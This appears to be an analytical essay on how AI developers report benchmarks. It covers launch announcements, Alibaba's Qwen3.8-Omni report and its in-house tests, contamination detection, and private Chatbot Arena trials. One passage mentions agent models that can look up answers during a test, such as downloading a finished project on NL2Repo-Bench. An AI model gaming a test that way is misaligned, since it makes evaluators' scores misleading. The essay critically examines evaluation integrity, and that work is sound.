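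Announcements can leave out much of what developers report elsewhere. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or for aspects of safety such as resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Baack and colleagues criticise this absence but note that developers usually put such results in model cards. For the multimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba's report gives 215 audio and audio-visual results, far more than would fit in the main table of a blog post.

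Documents other than announcements can help fill in a score table. The *benchpress score matrix*, a public collection of scores, draws on a model card from the Chinese developer MiniMax and on Google's page about its testing methods for Gemini 3 Pro. A table like this would probably include more scores than one built from announcements alone, but it would still have gaps, such as Qwen3.5-Omni's missing MELD score.

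Announcements still matter because many customers and journalists read nothing else, and a result deep in a technical report does little to correct the impression that the first chart gives. The study is good evidence about the comparisons that developers invite the public to make.

### Tests that developers made themselves

Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and used on its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. About half of the 36 (52.8%) came out in 2025, which Baack and colleagues see as a sign that the practice is growing.

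A developer that designs a test can choose tasks that suit its own model, perhaps without meaning to, because it is likely to test what it has been working on. The dataset lists Alibaba's paper on its image generator, Qwen-Image, as the source of Chinese Word, a test of whether image generators can write Chinese characters. This was one of the abilities Alibaba was promoting, but Chinese users also need it, and older tests largely ignored it.

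Developers sometimes report results on tests that competitors made. SimpleQA, which OpenAI created, ranks sixth among the tests Chinese developers report. A test's origin matters less once competitors can run it and choose to report it, although its maker still had the first chance to tune a model for it.

### What the data show about motive

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their best evidence is how developers label them. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that include it present it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This is fairly convincing evidence that marketing affects how developers present their scores, but it doesn't show that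 they hide bad ones, because relabeling a test doesn't change its score.

They also argue that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements came after that estimate. But chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the questions, so errors at that rate would affect about 5% of the whole test. A developer could reasonably accept that to report a score that readers can compare with competitors' scores.

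Information can also be missing from every developer's report for ordinary reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a set of reporting recommendations, and found that some of the recommended details appeared in none of the reports. The paper suggests that developers may not have thought to include them, or may have had practical reasons to leave them out, such as the risk of revealing dangerous information.

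A more basic obstacle is that the dataset contains no scores. It records which benchmarks each announcement highlighted and how the developer labelled them, but not how well the model did. This isn't enough to detect selective reporting, because a developer that hid every poor result could leave the same record as one that chose its tests before seeing any results.

Outsiders can still use the dataset to find cases to investigate. It gives each model's family and release date, so they can list the tests that a developer highlighted for one model and dropped for its successor. They could then run the dropped and retained tests on both models. If the same developer's successor models repeatedly improved much less on the dropped tests than on the retained ones, the pattern would be hard to explain as a routine change of benchmarks.

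## Developers' private tests and the Qwen3.8-Omni report

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, an omni-modal model, on 18 September 2026. The model's technical report, Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), has two main score tables for audio and audio-visual tasks, with 43 rows between them. Alibaba staff seem to have made or helped to make the tests in about 13 of those rows. The report's speech generation tables add several tests that only Alibaba can run.

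Readers can therefore check whether a developer's model does better on the developer's own tests. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash does better on its developer's audio-visual tests, by a wide margin, but not on its developer's audio tests. Most of that margin comes from two benchmarks, OmniVChat-Bench and ODUbench.

### Who made the tests

| Maker | Rows | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups | 30 | MMAU, MMAR, MMSU, VoiceBench, WorldSense, StreamingBench and others |
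| Alibaba, alone or with universities | 7 | OmniLingua-Bench (three tests), MuLA-Bench, OmniVChat-Bench, ODUbench, AliMeeting |
| Probably Alibaba with others | 6 | LongAudioSpan, Vox-Infinity, LAMAR-Bench, OmniCloze, Omni2Web, OmniEchoBench |
| Alibaba, in-house only | In separate tables | Accented Voice Cloning, LongSpeechGeneration, PhonePronunciation, SpeechSuperClue |

Qwen Team puts a star next to the in-house speech tests but doesn't mark Alibaba's part in the others, so readers have to look up who wrote each paper. *OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniVChat-Bench, and *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ODUbench. Alibaba staff and interns wrote both papers with university researchers, and in both they thank the Qwen team for computing power and models. Jin Xu, the first author of the reports on Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, is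 a corresponding author of both papers.

The only evidence for the six "probable" tests is that some of the same names appear in the reference list. Matching names can be misleading. OmniVideoBench also lists a Jin Xu as an author, but it otherwise looks like an outside test.

Chen and colleagues have put ODUbench's data and code online. Outsiders can't run OmniVChat-Bench until He and colleagues release it, as they have promised to do. Both papers came out in the same month as the model, so competitors had no time to prepare for either test.

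### The lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash

The table below shows Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in points. It leaves out speech recognition and translation, which use other scales, and averages the scores of any test that has several.

| Tests | Number | Qwen ahead on | Average lead | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, outside | 10 | 6 | +6.3 | +3.0 |
| Audio, Alibaba or probably Alibaba | 5 | 2 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
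| Audio-visual, outside | 13 | 5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Audio-visual, Alibaba or probably Alibaba | 5 | 5 | +11.8 | +11.9 |

The audio results show no sign that Alibaba's own tests favor its model. The model trails Gemini on three of the five Alibaba tests, and its largest audio lead (27.5 points) is on SpotSoundBench, an outside test of finding a sound within a recording.

The audio-visual results look very different. Qwen trails on eight of the 13 outside tests, by as much as 7.4 points on LVOmniBench, a test of long videos, but leads on all five of Alibaba's. The contrast is clearest among the tests that Qwen Team groups together as "interaction":

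| Interaction test | Maker | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIVD | Outside | 69.6 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Outside | 61.5 | 35.1 | 58.0 |
| StreamingBench | Outside | 80.8 | 57.1 | 79.9 |
| Omni2Web (average of two tracks) | Probably Alibaba | 54.2 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| ODUbench, audio-visual | Alibaba | 89.6 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| OmniVChat-Bench | Alibaba | 89.0 | 52.1 | 65.6 |

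Qwen3.8-Omni also gained more than 20 points over its predecessor on two outside tests, ProactiveVideoQA and StreamingBench, so it clearly improved at interaction. Those gains brought it roughly level with Gemini, whereas it finished more than 20 points ahead of Gemini on the developers' own tests, ODUbench and OmniVChat-Bench.

This could be innocent. Alibaba may have been filling gaps in older tests, as with its Chinese Word test. Five tests are also very few to generalise from.

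Alibaba's claims at launch were modest. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model beats Gemini 3.8 Flash overall on audio and comes close to it on audio-visual tasks. The outside tests are enough to support both claims.

The largest margins are on outside tests of transcribing several speakers, but they are hard to interpret. On AISHELL-4, a set of recorded meetings, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash has an error rate of 2.8% for working out who spoke when, against 66.4% for Gemini and 100.0% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus transcribes ordinary speech well, with 3.7% of words wrong on one of the WenetSpeech tests, so its 100.0% error rate probably means that it returned nothing in the required format. Gemini may have had a milder form of the same problem. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to formatting rather than how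 well the models process audio.

### OmniVChat-Bench

OmniVChat-Bench simulates a video call with an assistant. AI agents write a script, and a video generator turns it into a clip of a user talking to the camera. The tested model receives the clip and replies in text. The benchmark has 2,800 of these dialogues in English and Chinese, and human inspectors checked each clip.

An Alibaba language model, qwen3.7-max, judges each reply against a list of criteria arranged in tiers:

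*r* = Σ (*c* × *m*) / Σ *k*

Here *k* is the number of criteria in a tier, *m* is the number the reply meets, and *c* is 1 if the reply meets every criterion in all earlier tiers and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over the tiers from 1 upwards. Tier 0 only checks that the reply is in the user's language, and a reply that fails it scores zero overall.

In one example, a user asks what pattern is on a mug, which shows a red reindeer in silhouette. Tier 1 requires "reindeer", tier 2 requires both "red" and "silhouette", and tier 3 requires a relaxed tone that suits the festive room. The reply "It's a reindeer" earns one point out of four. "It's a red reindeer" earns two, and it can't earn a third for tone because it leaves out the silhouette. Most users would be happy with either answer. A model that has learned which details earn points can therefore score far above one that recognizes images just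 as well but gives shorter answers.

Qwen Team writes that the new model "ties the previous generation on OmniVChat-Bench at 89.0", but the previous model scores 52.1 in both of the report's tables that include the test. The tables are almost certainly right, since He and colleagues report 53.3 for the previous model. The sentence may be left over from a draft. The new model's score on OmniEchoBench also differs between the text (41.7) and the table (43.9).

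Gemini's score of 65.6 is also believable, because He and colleagues got similar scores of 66.7, 64.1 and 64.0 for three earlier Gemini Flash models. However, they got 49.4 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, while Qwen Team's table lists 45.2, and neither team explains the difference.

A Qwen model's rise from 52 to 89 in one generation is harder to explain. He and colleagues describe one method that could have contributed. They made 5,600 more dialogues with the same generator and used them to train an older model, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, rewarding it with the same kind of tiered score. Its result on OmniVChat-Bench rose from 46.5 to 65.2, almost level with the best Gemini model they tested.

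None of the training clips were in the test, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. It resembles Kimi-Audio's training on MELD, which taught that model patterns specific to one dataset along with the general skill. The trained model here also gained some general skill, since its score on 360 dialogues that people recorded themselves rose from 40.2 to 63.2. The best released model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 57.5. He and colleagues also designed the scoring for those recordings, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their criteria.

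Qwen Team doesn't disclose whether Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had similar training. If it did, the 23-point lead reflects both ability and that training, and nobody outside Alibaba can separate the two, though a score on the human recordings would help.

Bias in the judge is a less likely cause. Language models may rate replies from their own family higher, but the judge, qwen3.7-max, scored Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus much lower than all four Gemini models. A general bias toward Qwen would have raised that model's score too.

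### ODUbench

ODUbench tests whether a model can tell that a user wants something from it, and what. If a character on television asks what the weather will be, the assistant should stay silent. If the user holds up a cable and asks whether "this one" fits, the assistant has to look at the cable. The main set contains 1,801 synthetic scenes and 277 that actors recorded. The overall score is a weighted average:

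score = 0.15*D* + 0.60*K* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*W* + 0.05*P*

*D* measures whether the model detects that there is a request, *K* how much of the key information about the request it recovers, *T* whether it finds the right moment, *W* how well it transcribes the words, and *P* whether it describes the speaker correctly. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-Flash, scores *K*.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on the audio-visual scenes and presented the results as evidence of a serious weakness in current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 72.6. Qwen Team's table lists Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash at 89.6 but omits Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's lead over the best Gemini result is therefore 17 points, rather than the 23 in the table.

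An overall score of 89.57 requires *K* to be at least (89.57 − 40)/0.60, or 82.6%, even if Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had perfect marks on everything else. The highest *K* that Chen and colleagues found was 65.8%, for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Alibaba's new model therefore scored at least 16.8 points higher on the part of the test they consider most important, in the month they published the test.

Qwen Team's scores for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Seed 2.0 Lite match those of Chen and colleagues after rounding. Alibaba probably used one set of results in both places, so the match doesn't confirm the scores independently.

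The synthetic scenes may also favor Qwen models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max wrote the scripts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by 3.4 points on the synthetic Chinese scenes and by 8.5 on the recorded ones. However, Chen and colleagues suggest that background noise and accents in the recordings account for part of the decline in some models, and 277 recordings is a small sample. Qwen Team doesn't report synthetic and recorded results separately for the new model, but outsiders could, because ODUbench is public and Alibaba sells access to the model.

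### Speech tests that only Alibaba can run

The in-house tests cover speech generation, where a model reads a text aloud, often in a cloned voice. A common measure is the error rate when the generated speech is transcribed. The table compares Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, the version for live conversation, with the better of two competing voice-cloning systems, ByteDance's SeedAudio and MiniMax-Speech-2.8.

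| Voice-cloning test | In-house | Qwen error rate (%) | Better competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongSpeechGeneration, Chinese | Yes | 1.74 | 7.11 |
| SwanBench-Speech, Chinese | No | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| LongSpeechGeneration, English | Yes | 1.59 | 5.09 |
| SwanBench-Speech, English | No | 2.37 | 3.46 |
| Accented Voice Cloning | Yes | 5.03 | 7.48 |
| SEED, hard items | No | 5.29 | 7.70 |

Qwen Team cites both SwanBench-Speech and Alibaba's own test, LongSpeechGeneration, as evidence that Qwen3.8-Omni stays accurate over long passages. The model makes about a quarter as many errors in Chinese as the better of its two competitors on LongSpeechGeneration, but more errors than either on SwanBench-Speech. The tests may differ in length or style, but readers can't check this because they can't see the LongSpeechGeneration texts.

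On the other tests, Qwen3.8-Omni's lead is little or no larger in-house than on public tests. Its error rate is about a third lower than the better competitor's on both the in-house accent test and the hard items from SEED.

Alibaba also published in-house results in which its model loses. In tests with preset voices, Google's Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash wins a naturalness comparison by 74.2% to 72.7% and follows requested speaking styles slightly more reliably. It also makes fewer errors in English on SpeechSuperClue. Alibaba may still have run other in-house tests that it did not mention, and outsiders cannot repeat the ones it published.

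### How Alibaba ran the other models

For many of the text and image tests, Qwen Team describes the software, the temperature or the judge. In its notes on the audio and audio-visual tests, the team explains the metrics and lists the languages, but gives no prompts, temperatures or thinking levels for any model. Readers therefore don't know whether Gemini was allowed as much reasoning as Qwen.

Where Alibaba does disclose differences, they don't all favour its own model:

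- On MathVision, a test of mathematics in images, Alibaba's model got one fixed prompt, while each competitor was credited with the better of two runs, with and without a formatting instruction.
- On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Alibaba corrected faulty tasks and reran most models on the new version, but copied the published score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores in that row therefore don't all come from the same test.
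- The realtime version of Qwen answered without thinking first. Its competitors' scores are identical to those in the main tables, so Alibaba compared a fast version of its own model with the standard versions of the others. It still scored 82.3 on OmniVChat-Bench.
- On three video tests, Alibaba also let Qwen and Gemini search through the video with Qwen Code, its own agent software. On LVOmniBench, Qwen rose from 63.3 to 73.6 while Gemini stayed at 70.7. Gemini might have gained more from software built for it, although it kept its lead on the other two tests.

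Qwen Team claims an average gain of more than 25% over the previous model across 29 evaluations, but doesn't list them. 凤凰网科技 reports a gain of more than 26% across 30. Both figures may be correct, but an outsider can't recompute either.

Qwen Team's headline figure for the previous model was its count of 215 leading results. According to The Decoder, 199 of these were on tasks in particular languages, 156 in translation and 43 in recognition. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is slightly worse than its predecessor at this kind of task. On FLEURS, tested here in 60 languages, the recognition error rose from 7.2% to 9.3% and the translation score fell from 32.2 to 31.8. Alibaba published both results in the main audio table but stopped using the old count as its headline, so it changed its emphasis without hiding the results.

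### MuLA-Bench: two almost identical scores

*MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a test of long recordings in 16 languages, with 5,038 open-ended questions about 1,378 hours of audio. It reports 73.40% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Qwen Team reports 73.43%. This close match is not an independent replication, because seven of the paper's eight authors list Alibaba as an affiliation and the benchmark is in the Qwen team's own code repository.

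They probably didn't run the test twice either. Yang and colleagues report that Gemini returned a valid answer to 5,036 questions and answered 3,698 correctly.

- 3,698 / 5,038 = 73.40%
- 3,698 / 5,036 = 73.43%

Alibaba may have scored the same answers in two ways, once counting two failed replies as wrong and once leaving them out, which would explain the small difference. The two scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (33.98% and 34.04%) fit this explanation exactly. Those for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Seed 2.0 Lite fit only roughly, so Alibaba may have repeated some of the requests.

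The choice makes no practical difference for Gemini but matters more for Seed 2.0 Lite, which failed to return a valid answer to 122 questions. Its score is 56.91% in the paper and 58.06% in Qwen Team's table.

MuLA-Bench is still much easier to check than the in-house tests. Yang and colleagues published the questions, the exact model versions, the prompt, the number of valid replies and a margin of error for each score. They used each provider's default thinking level. A paid language expert reviewed every question, and people who rescored 117 answers agreed with the automatic judge on 114 of them.

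The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rather than a Qwen model, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 72.60%, just behind Gemini. Alibaba thus published the result of a test it had made itself, even though its own model did not get the top score.

### OpenAI, Google and video generation

Alibaba's audio and audio-visual tables contain no OpenAI model, but Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime-2 on the audio-only part of ODUbench, which anyone can rerun. It scored 63.8, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.4) and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (74.7), and it responded in 63.4% of the scenes where nobody asked it for anything. It also did poorly at marking when a request occurred, which matters little in a live conversation, but it would still trail both models if timing didn't count. Leaving it out of the table therefore didn't make Alibaba's model look better.

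The same is true of Gemini's scores on MuLA-Bench and the outside benchmarks, but not of Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash's 74.2% for naturalness or its 86.6% on PhonePronunciation, because Alibaba owns those tests. Google cannot challenge the low results or verify the high ones, even though they describe its own product.

Alibaba relied on an outside ranking for its video generator, Wan3.0. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), a report from the company's September conference, states that Wan3.0 came first in both text-to-video and video editing on the lists of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The ranking is better evidence than an in-house test because Alibaba doesn't control it, though customers still can't reproduce it.

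### The case for keeping a test private

Developers have good reasons to withhold a test, mainly that contamination is very hard to prevent with multimodal models. Qwen Team trained the previous model on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. MuLA-Bench consists of 1,378 hours of existing recordings, so a developer would have to find and remove roughly one hour in every 70,000, including copies with different titles, file formats or lengths. Even an honest developer could easily miss some.

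Developers can also tune for public tests. *LLM Olympiad*, a position paper from March 2026, points out that developers try many prompts and settings on a test once it becomes popular, and that a detail such as the order of the examples in a prompt can change which model wins. The paper therefore treats secrecy as a real advantage of closed tests.

Some recordings shouldn't be public. The actors in ODUbench agreed that others could use their faces and voices only for evaluation, and customers of a voice assistant have agreed to even less. A company also can't wait for an outside group to create a test for every new feature, such as cloning a voice with a regional accent.

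Researchers have measured how much a leak can help. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) introduced MM-Detect, a method for finding contamination in models that take in images and text. For a multiple-choice question, it changes the order of the options. For a caption, it rewords the sentence by translating it into another language and back, then hides a key word for the model to guess. A model that understands the picture should do about as well as before, while one that memorised the original should do worse:

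Δ = *PCR* − *CR*

*CR* is the share of correct answers on the original items, and *PCR* is the share on the altered ones. A strongly negative Δ is a sign of contamination.

To check the method, the researchers deliberately trained models with seven billion parameters on test data. Leaking the ScienceQA test set raised *CR* by 9.0% on average and *PCR* by 5.9%. Leaking the validation set of NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, raised them by 5.2% and 1.1%. Δ fell in both cases, so MM-Detect detected the leaks. But *PCR* also rose, so altering the items removed only part of the unfair advantage.

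The method is harder to use on a commercial model. The researchers could compare their models with versions that hadn't seen the test, but outsiders usually don't have such versions. A model can also be sensitive to the order of the options without having seen the test, because it favours certain positions.

Two examples from 2026 show advantages that MM-Detect wasn't designed to find. Training by He and colleagues raised a model's score by almost 19 points without any test items leaking, because the practice material came from the same generator as the test. Models that work as agents can also look up answers during a test. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a model must write an entire software project, Qwen Team had to block commands that would have downloaded the finished project.

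Contamination is a strong argument for keeping a test secret from everyone, including the developer whose model is being tested. When a developer keeps its own test private, competitors cannot train on it, but the developer still can. Its staff can also read the items, train the model on similar ones and choose between versions of the model by their scores on the test. Even if they do this in good faith, as part of ordinary development, the final score will overstate how well the model does on new material.

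### Tests held by outside bodies

An organisation that doesn't build models can hold the test items instead, so that no developer sees them in advance. This removes the advantage a developer has on its own test, but it creates other problems.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, look at companies that write private tests and hire experts to grade the answers. These companies' clients often include the AI developers whose models they rank, which gives the companies a financial reason to keep those developers happy. The tests can also favour customers even when everyone involved is honest. If a company sells training data written by the experts who grade its tests, Bansal and Maini expect that models trained on that data will tend to answer in the way those experts like.

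The holder of a private test decides which models to test and when, so a small developer may wait longer for a score than a large client. After a few rounds of testing, the developer of a closed model could have most of the items in its server logs, and the holder has to trust it not to use them.

Finally, readers can't check the items in a private test. FutureHouse found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, which is public, but similar errors could stay in a private test for years.

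*IBIB* (2026) describes a private test of AI systems for businesses. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They concede that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader" and that they alone vouch for the answer key. They think the owner of a private test should at least publish invented sample items for every part of it, the spread of difficulty, and a record of what happened to each run. The record of runs would help most against selective reporting, because it would show results that the owner obtained and then left out. It wouldn't reveal a wrong answer in the key, which only someone with access to the items could find.

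## Private trials on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena avoids some weaknesses of in-house tests because an outside organisation runs it and its users write the questions. But developers can test unreleased models there under code names, see the scores, and then decide what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 code-named Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 16 more on the image leaderboard.

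*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that testing just ten variants can raise the best score by about 100 points. If 27 equally good models each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the best score only about 13 points above their true level. The Llama 4 ranking was misleading mainly because the version Meta put on the leaderboard wasn't the one it released.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena chooses two models and shows a visitor their answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

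A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena (later LMArena, now just Arena) therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one rating *R* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

The software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

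The top models differ little in score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. Under the rating formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place.

A single rating per model is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. They think this is because users compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard order.

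Ratings also contain sampling error. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues derive a standard error of about 347/√*v* points after *v* votes, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the results behind each rating are a representative sample, and selective disclosure breaks this assumption. If a developer tests ten variants and publishes the best score, the published variant is more likely than the others to have had lucky votes, even if every vote is honest. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one variant's error is below *x*, the chance that the errors of all *N* variants are below *x* is *F*(*x*)^*N*. The highest score is therefore too high on average, even though each individual score is unbiased.

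### Who ran private trials

Singh and colleagues combined sources covering two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. The Arena removes private trials from the data it publishes, so the team also wrote a program that used the site like an ordinary visitor, about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. The program asked each model what it was and who had trained it. The Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. The program collected 5,864 comparisons on the main leaderboard and about 500 on the image leaderboard.

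| Developer | Private models on the main leaderboard | Additional ones on the image leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Unidentified | 14 | 0 |

Meta therefore had 43 code names in total. Some of the 27 may also have been on the image leaderboard, so the number there is at least 16.

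Different code names don't always refer to different models, though. Two names on OpenAI's list differ only in their endings, "text" and "vis", and look like one model entered on both leaderboards. Meta may have done the same under unrelated names.

Identifying models by their replies is also imperfect. LMArena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. Nvidia's models were built on Meta's Llama, so a model that replies "Llama, trained by Meta" could be another company's adaptation. Two of the 27 identifications depend on a single reply. These errors could change the count by a few but are unlikely to change the overall conclusion, since most of the models gave the same answer many times.

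More importantly, Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores. Messing (2026) writes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that Meta published only the top scorer of the 27. The 2025 data from Singh and colleagues show that Meta could have done this, but not that it did.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few large companies, and found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that Cohere had tested nine variants since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

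Both sides are partly right. The policy on unreleased models was public, but LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the old text hadn't made this clear and some developers may not have known they could. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study included Cohere's own trials.

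### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer tests *n* equally good variants, and their ratings have normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*. The highest rating will then be, on average, 1.54*s* above the truth for *n* = 10 and 2.0*s* for *n* = 27. Combined with the formula for the standard error, this gives:

| Votes per variant | *s* | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
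| 163 | 27.2 | +42 | +54 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | +17 | +22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | +10 | +13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | +5 | +7 |

Messing got similar results by resampling 4,676 real Arena comparisons. The models had a median of 163 comparisons each, and the best of 27 gained 45 points. Messing projects that the gain would fall to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model.

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case, but their approximation, *s*√(2 ln *n*), is too high for small *n*. The exact multiplier for 50 variants is 2.25, which gives 14 points. With this correction, the two estimates for equally good models differ by only a few points. Places are about three points apart, so a gain of 13 points could still move a model up four places.

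Real variants aren't equally good, and then the developer also gains by finding a better one. If their true ratings have standard deviation *t*, and *c* is the multiplier for *n* (2.0 for 27), the expected gain of the top scorer over the average variant has two parts:

- real gain = *c* × *t*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)
- luck = *c* × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Spread of true ratings, *t* | Apparent gain | Real gain | Luck |
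|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more the developer gains and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. New votes would remove the part due to luck but not the real gain. This distinction explains much of the dispute. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, while LMArena counts only the part due to luck and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

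LMArena has the better argument about accuracy. If the developer releases the variant it chose, that variant's rating correctly predicts how often voters will prefer it, apart from the few points of luck. But Singh and colleagues have a good argument about fairness. In one of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants. The winning model is the more popular of the two on the leaderboard, but the other developer might have had a better variant that it never got to test.

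It also matters why a variant wins extra votes. The variant may be more accurate, or it may be more flattering or better formatted, and the formulas can't be used to tell which.

### Where the 100 points come from

Singh and colleagues drew the ratings of imaginary variants from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. They did this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. With ten variants, the highest rating was about 100 points above the average.

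This simulation uses no votes, so its result depends entirely on the chosen standard deviation, as LMArena and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, both correctly object. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is more than the gap between first and 20th place in early 2026, and seems far too large for final candidates from a single project.

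The paper isn't consistent about the size of the effect either. Its appendix gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants in what it describes as the same simulation, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. That figure is more believable, but it is still an assumption, because only Meta and the Arena know how far apart Meta's variants were.

### The live experiment

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, a model that takes in images and text, without telling the Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

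LMArena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error. It gives the scores of the identical copies as 1069 (± 27) and 1054 (± about 20), so chance could easily explain the difference.

That's true, but it doesn't refute the paper. The copies were identical, so the gap could only be due to chance, and a developer who published the higher score would have gained from it. The experiment does exaggerate the usual effect, since its margins are about twice as wide as the ±12 points expected after 3,000 votes.

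The result for the larger model is harder to interpret. If its margins of error were similar, the 38-point gap would be a little over twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference between the versions plus some luck. One pair isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Access to users' prompts

Private trials also give developers data. When a developer serves a model through its own system, it sees every prompt that Arena users send to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate the shares of all Arena data as follows:

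| Group | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Closed models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licence isn't fully open. Including these models raises the share in the table to 38.6%.

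The site also showed some models far more often than others. One Google model appeared in 34% of the comparisons that the researchers' program collected on a single day, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. These figures have a best-of-*n* problem too, because each is a developer's highest daily figure, and a developer with many models has more chances of an unusually high day. OpenAI's highest figure, also 34%, comes from 100 comparisons on the day after the date in the model's name. But the gap between 3% and 34% is too large to be due to luck. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, which would favour large developers even if LMArena didn't intend it to.

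Old prompts are useful because users send some of them again. In a set of 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received, about 20% on average were duplicates. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

To estimate how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their final training data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to check general ability.

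| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
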